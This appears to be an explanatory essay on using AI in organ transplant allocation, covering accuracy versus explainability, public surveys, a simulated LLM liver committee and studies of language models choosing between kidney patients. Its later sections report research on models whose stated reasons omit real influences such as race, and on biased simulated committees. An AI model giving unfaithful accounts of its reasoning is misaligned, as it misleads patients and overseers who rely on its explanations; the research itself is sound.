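Rueda and colleagues accept that accuracy matters for justice, because a liver given to the wrong patient is wasted. But they think a fair result also requires a fair procedure, which a black box threatens. In their view, patients who lose a place are entitled to know why, and someone must be able to check that irrelevant traits played no part and take responsibility if they did.

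They object less to black boxes for prioritising, which only settles the order in which people receive a treatment, than for rationing, which denies it to some of them. They see little problem with a black box deciding who gets an intensive-care bed first if everyone gets one eventually. If three livers are available for three compatible patients, accuracy may matter more than explanation because nobody goes without.

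The distinction between setting priorities and rationing is useful in principle but hard to apply to a waiting list. A liver list sets an order of priority for patients who live long enough to receive a transplant, but it amounts to rationing for those who die waiting. Nobody can say in advance who will die waiting, and a delay of a day can be fatal in intensive care too. Even with three livers for three patients, one of them gets the worst liver. A hospital that followed Rueda and colleagues' reasoning would probably have to treat nearly every use of a donor organ as rationing.

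Both sides also assume that hospitals face a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. Rueda and colleagues write that more accurate predictions of graft survival come only at the expense of explanation, but they relied on early studies of neural networks, which larger comparisons have since mostly contradicted. If a regression predicts survival after a liver transplant as well as a network does, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the network.

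### Justifying a decision without explaining the model

A third position is that a hospital must be able to justify its decision even if it cannot explain the model. Rueda and colleagues cite Theunissen and Browning (2022), who argue that institutions should explain why they adopted a system. Rueda and colleagues also recommend telling patients why the hospital uses AI, what ethical considerations went into its design, and which criteria guide the distribution. They stress that a prediction is not yet a decision. The people who use the prediction to make a decision can give their reasons even if they cannot explain the model.

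The quality of such a justification depends on which part of the decision the black box makes. If a network ranks patients A and B directly, the hospital can tell patient A little beyond the fact that the system has a good record. But the hospital could instead use the network only to estimate benefit, and feed that estimate into the readable score. The network would supply B's benefit estimate of 0.9, and the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would stay visible. The hospital could then tell patient A that it gives urgency the most weight, that B was expected to benefit more and had waited longer, and how often such estimates had proved right.

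The committee could still dispute the weights, but it would have to judge the estimate of benefit by its track record, as people judge a laboratory test whose chemistry they don't understand. This preserves most of what Demaree-Cotton and colleagues wanted from stated weights, because the weights express the value judgements, which are what a committee most needs to debate.

It has two weaknesses. Someone must choose what the network predicts, and that choice can hide a value judgement, as the UK liver score's five-year limit did. The predictions may also be too imprecise to rank patients whose scores are close. A drop of just over 0.03 in B's estimated benefit would put A first, and models that barely separate survivors from non-survivors can't reliably detect a difference that small.

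### What the public prefers

Many ethicists assume that patients want explanations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, that considered the question. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. They spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI, and voted for one of three systems for each use.

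| Accuracy | Explanation | Votes for kidney transplants | Votes for criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human experts | Full | 1 | 15 |
| Equal to human experts | Partial | 2 | 13 |
| Better than human experts | None | 33 | 8 |

The jurors reasoned that a more accurate match would waste fewer kidneys and spare patients a failed transplant. Some thought the most accurate system was also the fairest because it would consider only how well the organ suited the patient. One compared a transplant to a lottery, in which "you just need to know that you won".

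That comparison leaves out patients who don't get a kidney. They have more reason than recipients to contest the decision, and may want to know whether the reason for it was medical, mistaken or unfair. At least one juror raised this kind of concern, writing that there would be no recourse when something went wrong and that the data would favour people who were already healthier. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to create a clear choice, so the vote shows what people would give up for a large gain in accuracy, and transplant models have not yet delivered one.

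Larger surveys have had similar results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. Participants thought it was more important for an AI to be explainable when it was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines in short supply. But when they had to place a slider between a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was never accurate, they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more so when the resource was scarce. The effect of scarcity was tiny in the largest study. Few people would choose an AI that is never accurate, so the slider's extremes probably pushed participants towards accuracy.

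*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* surveyed 172 lay people in the UK. About 69% found the use of AI acceptable, and respondents valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency more than interpretability. They were divided on whether developers should train the system on past decisions or give it explicit objectives. The choice matters for deliberation because explicit objectives are much easier to debate.

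Other surveys seem to show the opposite. Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, asked 596 people in Singapore to choose repeatedly between hypothetical medical AI systems with different features. Explainability accounted for 27.7% of the total importance people attached to the features, and the quality of the AI's suggestions for about 9%. Dermatology patients in a study cited by *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* also ranked explainability (26.6%) above accuracy (20.6%).

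Part of the conflict comes from the options respondents were given. In Singapore, even the worst system was as good as a doctor, so respondents never had to accept worse advice than a doctor's to get an explanation. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,000 US adults about diagnosing a rash and included an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Performance mattered most in that survey, and people were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. The survey did not test explanations.

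This can't be the whole answer, because the English jurors could also have chosen a system as good as human experts with a partial explanation, and only two of them did for kidneys. They had spent days discussing what a failed match would mean, and in return for accepting more of them they would have received only a list of the variables that mattered. The Singapore survey offered an AI that people could explain as well as a doctor explains a decision, which is far more than SHAP or LIME can provide.

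People are more consistent in wanting a human to be responsible. Responsibility was the most important feature in Singapore, at 31.5%, and having a clinician present raised Americans' chance of choosing a visit by 18 points. UK transplant recipients are open to AI as long as clinicians remain clearly responsible for decisions, according to *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. But these patients had all received an organ, and people whom a committee had turned down might care more about the reasons.

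## Language models that give reasons for an allocation

A language model such as ChatGPT is a much larger black box than the networks that match livers to patients, but a committee can ask it who should get an organ and receive a ranking, a set of weights that adds up to 1, and a page of reasons like those a colleague might write. The model produces the reasons the same way it produces the ranking, by predicting which words come next, and not by reading out its own calculation. The stated weights could accurately describe how it reached the ranking, or they could just be the weights that people usually mention in such discussions.

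### A simulated liver committee

Researchers at University Health Network, a hospital group in Toronto, have come closest to automating a selection committee. They had a language model play four members of a liver transplant committee: a transplant surgeon, a hepatologist (liver specialist), a cardiologist and a social worker. Each role ran as a separate agent, and the agents decided jointly on each patient. *The AI Agent in the Room* (Hasjim, Azafar and Lee, 2024) first described the system, and The Lancet Digital Health published the full study in April 2026.

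According to UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making*, the agents had to judge whether a transplant was likely to improve a patient's survival at six months or a year. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* reports that the system predicted survival with 95% accuracy at six months and 92% at one year, and was over 98% accurate at identifying conditions that rule out a transplant.

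The survival figures come from a US registry of more than 8,000 adults who had received a liver transplant, so a real committee had already accepted all of them. The system erred when it accepted patients who died before the deadline or declined patients the real committee had accepted.

Most liver recipients survive the first year, so high accuracy is easy to reach. In an invented example where 900 of 1,000 recipients live for a year, a system that accepted everyone would be 90% accurate. A system that accepted 890 of the survivors and declined 30 of the 100 who died would be 92% accurate, but it would still have accepted 70 patients who died. To judge the published 92%, a committee would need to know how many of the patients who died the system had declined.

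Records of recipients also can't show how the system would treat patients whom committees turn away, so the researchers simulated patients with known contraindications, including conditions that automatically exclude a transplant. But committees rarely need help with automatic exclusions as they do with patients who have started drinking again or whose only carer is also ill. Even a registry of refused patients would not show whether the committee or the system was right, because nobody knows how long those patients would have lived with a new liver.

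Survival after a transplant does not measure its benefit, because a patient who would have lived through the year without one also counts as a success. Like METHAD, the agents assessed one patient at a time, so their output could not determine which of two patients should go first.

UHN attributes the errors largely to cancer and complicated medical histories. The review *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* adds that the version in the 2024 preprint failed to identify lack of social support and severe heart and lung disease as important risks. The system included social worker and cardiologist agents. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that each agent did focus on factors specific to its role, with the cardiologist agent concentrating on cardiac history, so an agent can evidently focus on the right subject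 and still miss important risks.

No published account describes a real committee using the system to make decisions. Ramesh and colleagues report silent trials at UHN, where the system was 91% accurate, and at several centres abroad. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients' data, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. Such a trial can show how well the system performs outside the registry, but not whether its advice would improve a discussion or cut it short.

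### Bias in simulated and real committees

The Toronto system was developed partly because clinicians' unconscious biases can influence listing decisions. A simulated committee can also be biased. *When AI Decides Who Gets an Organ*, a position paper from 2026, describes a simulated liver committee whose agents performed well overall but still put patients at a disadvantage because of their sex, ethnicity or socioeconomic status. The agents relied on insurance type, education and neighbourhood deprivation. Not all of this is clearly a malfunction, since finances and insurance were also the criterion that US kidney centres most often listed on their websites.

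*A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues) used a language model to study listing decisions that people had already made. Psychosocial and social risk factors were each associated with a 5 to 14 percentage point lower chance of joining the liver transplant waiting list, comparable to the effect of clinical measures. These factors accounted for 42.6% of the difference in listing for Asian patients, while measures of liver health explained 36.8%.

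A committee might learn more about how it weighs different factors from this than from a model's opinion on its next patient. But the figures are only associations, so a committee that seems to penalise patients for poor family support may be responding to something else those patients have in common.

### How models choose between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025 on choices between two patients, using cases that earlier researchers had given to people. In the first set, 14 pairs of patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. Their choices were less predictable when the number of dependants differed. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer, and some other models favoured the patient with more only when the two were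 otherwise identical.

In the second set, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally put age above drinking, but sometimes chose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was in remission. Many models put drinking above age. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

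A model that follows such a rule uses the other facts only when the patients tie on the first, so it doesn't weigh the considerations against each other. A committee could discover this from the model's choices but could not rely on its explanation to reveal it. If a DeepSeek model had written that it balanced age, drinking and health, the explanation would have made its choices seem more thoughtful than they were.

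The models also followed human majorities closely on easy pairs from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, but often differed from them on hard ones. The models gave more weight to expected years of life and ability to work, while people gave more to waiting time and obesity. Differing from the majority isn't necessarily a mistake, and people were almost evenly split on some of these pairs.

When the researchers let respondents flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, the human participants did so fairly regularly, but the models almost never did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made some difference to a few models, but indecision remained rare. A committee advised by such a model would not learn when a case is close, which is one of the most useful things an adviser could reveal.

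The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller models by training them further on 3,960 decisions, 30 from each of 132 people. The paper describes this dataset as small. The table shows how often each model predicted the same people's next ten decisions.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
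| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Decision tree | | 78% | | 64% |

Fine-tuning improved every model, but the decision tree, which people can read, did about as well as the best of them. No single model could have scored 100%, because the participants disagreed with each other. Fine-tuning also made the models express indecision by choosing a coin flip, but more than 60% of their coin flips came on cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A committee that used these coin flips to identify hard cases would often pick the wrong ones.

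Some newer models disagree with each other too. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 short dilemmas. On average, two models gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from Llama 3 8B, a small, older model that approved the proposed action in 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the others.

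Each model gave the same answer in all three runs for between 85% and 100% of the dilemmas. The models' median self-reported confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. A hospital that consulted only one model would therefore see a consistent and fairly confident answer, with no indication that another model might have given the opposite one.

### ChatGPT compared with METHAD

Meier, one of METHAD's developers, compares its numerical advice with ChatGPT's written advice. He uses a case that other researchers gave ChatGPT in 2023, in which a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section although a complication may endanger her and the baby. ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles of medical ethics, including justice, which METHAD leaves out.

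Meier thinks ChatGPT handled beneficence and justice well but made serious mistakes about autonomy and avoiding harm. It confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake would be ethically equivalent to doing so for the baby's. In Meier's view, only the need to protect the baby could outweigh her refusal. ChatGPT argued fluently but made a similar error to METHAD, which originally had trouble with competent refusals too.

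ChatGPT also declined to recommend an action. Meier attributes such caution to companies' content policies for their chatbots, and he would like a tool that gives both a definite number, as METHAD does, and a verbal justification. For now, he would use both kinds of system to train people in moral reasoning. One conversation from 2023 is little evidence about current chatbots, but Meier also objects that a chatbot's justification doesn't necessarily give the reasons that produced its answer, and this objection applies however good the answer is.

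The tool Meier wants would have to avoid this problem too. If a language model wrote a justification for the number without access to the calculation, the justification might not reflect how the number was calculated. A safer design would have the model explain a score with readable weights, so the committee could check the explanation against them.

### Testing whether stated reasons are the real ones

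Researchers can test a model's stated reason without understanding how the model works internally. They ask it for a decision and an explanation, change one fact about the case, and submit the revised case in a fresh conversation so the first answer can't influence the second. Then they check whether the decision changed and whether the original explanation mentioned that fact.

| | Explanation mentioned the fact | Explanation left it out |
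|---|---|---|
| **Answer changed** | Consistent with a faithful explanation | Hidden influence |
| **Answer stayed the same** | Influence not confirmed | Consistent with a faithful explanation |

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the fact had no influence. In the invented allocation score, cutting B's waiting time from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers B's score by 0.06. If B had led A by 0.15, B would still come first, but an explanation that mentioned waiting time would have been accurate. Researchers can reduce this problem by making larger changes or testing cases that are nearly tied.

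*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes an example of a model leaving an influence on its prediction out of its explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive manager who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave occupation as the dominant factor. When the researchers changed the person to Black and divorced but kept the occupation the same, the prediction reversed. Neither race nor marital status had appeared in the explanation. Because both were changed together, the example doesn't show which one affected the prediction.

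The paper presents this as a highly misleading case, but argues that models' explanations still help people predict how the models will behave. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the exceptions matter more in allocation, because explanations that are usually accurate but omit race when race made the difference would fail the patients who most need them.

Similar omissions occur even when no one tries to induce them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises the main studies. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing features that the explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justify answers after the fact when asked ordinary questions, at rates that vary widely between commercial models.

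Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the test to medicine. They removed one step at a time from chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before its answer. Only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removal improved answers about as often as it made them worse. The 10% probably understates how much the reasoning mattered, because if two steps make the same point, removing either one alone will change nothing, although removing both might.

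*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. This may be because a model recognises a familiar question from many clues at once, so removing a clue that the explanation cites doesn't change the answer. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system's explanations describe how it works just because its answers are usually right.

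A committee could instead ask a model what would have changed its answer. For the invented score, a correct reply would be that A would come first if B's expected benefit fell below 0.867. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) checks such replies by making the suggested change and running the model again, and finds them unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures the size of the suggested change. Size matters because a model could always suggest an extreme change that reverses the ranking, such as B no longer needing a kidney.

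The two kinds of explanation can also conflict. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two database records described the same thing. The features that ChatGPT-5 rated as most important overlapped little with the ones it changed to reverse its answer, while Claude 4.6 was more consistent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of models on clinical cases, warns against combining the two kinds of explanation into one score, because a model may explain its current answer well but be poor at identifying a realistic change that would justify a different one.

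Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) has a sceptical title, but it cites a reply arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that influenced it. That is a fair point, since any short explanation leaves things out. But a patient could reasonably object to an explanation that left out insurance, even if they could overlook a missing detail about creatinine.

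### Models that report their own weights

Most of these studies examine the explanations that models happen to give. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give each factor in a decision. To check the reports against the true weights, they trained known weights into GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. The options differed in five features, such as ceiling height, and each feature had a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character but did not give them the weights. Common sense was no help because the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

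The researchers then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate how heavily they weighted each feature. The estimated weights correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each feature. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the estimated ones.

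| Weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained in, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for some characters and tested them on others. The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, so the improvement extended to weights that the models already had. Models that had not gone through the first round of training could not guess the trained-in weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

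This is good evidence that a model's account of its weights can contain information about them. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the best result for people, the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found. They don't claim that the models introspected, since training a preference into a model may also train it to describe that preference correctly.

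The correlations are less impressive for allocation than they appear, because a model can score well by getting only the direction of each weight right, that is, whether a feature counts for or against. If weights are drawn evenly between −100 and 100, getting every direction right with no information about size would give a correlation of about 0.87. Getting 93% of the directions right would be enough for 0.75. A selection committee already knows that urgency counts in a patient's favour. It wants to know whether the weight on urgency is 0.5 or 0.4, and these correlations don't show that a model could report weights that precisely.

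Instead of relying on the model's report, a hospital could fit weights to the model's choices between invented patients, as researchers did with the Plymouth doctors' ratings. This would also reveal a rule like the DeepSeek models' heavy reliance on age, if the hospital checked whether a weighted sum described the choices well. The hospital would have to refit the weights whenever the supplier changed the model.

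### What a committee could do with unfaithful reasons

Plunkett and colleagues suggest treating models' reports as hypotheses to investigate, and a committee can sometimes do this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a language model recommends patient A and states weights of 0.5 for urgency, 0.3 for benefit and 0.2 for waiting time. The members apply these weights to the patients' scores, get 0.63 for A and 0.64 for B, and see that the stated weights can't have produced the recommendation. If the model had recommended B, its recommendation would have matched the stated weights, but this wouldn't show that it had used them, because other weights, such as 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, also favour B.

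Weights that the model didn't use can still be useful for comparison. The figures 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are one possible view of what matters, and the committee can ask a member who would give benefit a weight of 0.6 to defend the difference. This keeps part of Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument. But the committee could no longer say that it rejected the recommendation because the system undervalued benefit, since members wouldn't know how the system had valued benefit.

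Reasons in words work in much the same way. If the model writes that B's long wait followed a late referral, a coordinator can look up the referral date and the members can discuss whether the delay should count. The reason may be true, relevant and new to the committee even if it had no effect on the ranking. The members could ask for the evidence for and against each patient, as in Tim Miller's proposal, to get such reasons without a recommendation that might sway them.

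If the explanation doesn't mention a factor such as insurance, sex or ethnicity, the committee can't take that as evidence that the factor played no part, as the example of the executive manager shows.

A hospital also should not give patient A the model's text as the reason for putting B first. If the members have checked a reason and decided that it justifies their ranking, they can give it as their own and answer A's questions about it. They could still be wrong about what persuaded them, but A could challenge them, and they would be prepared to defend the reason.
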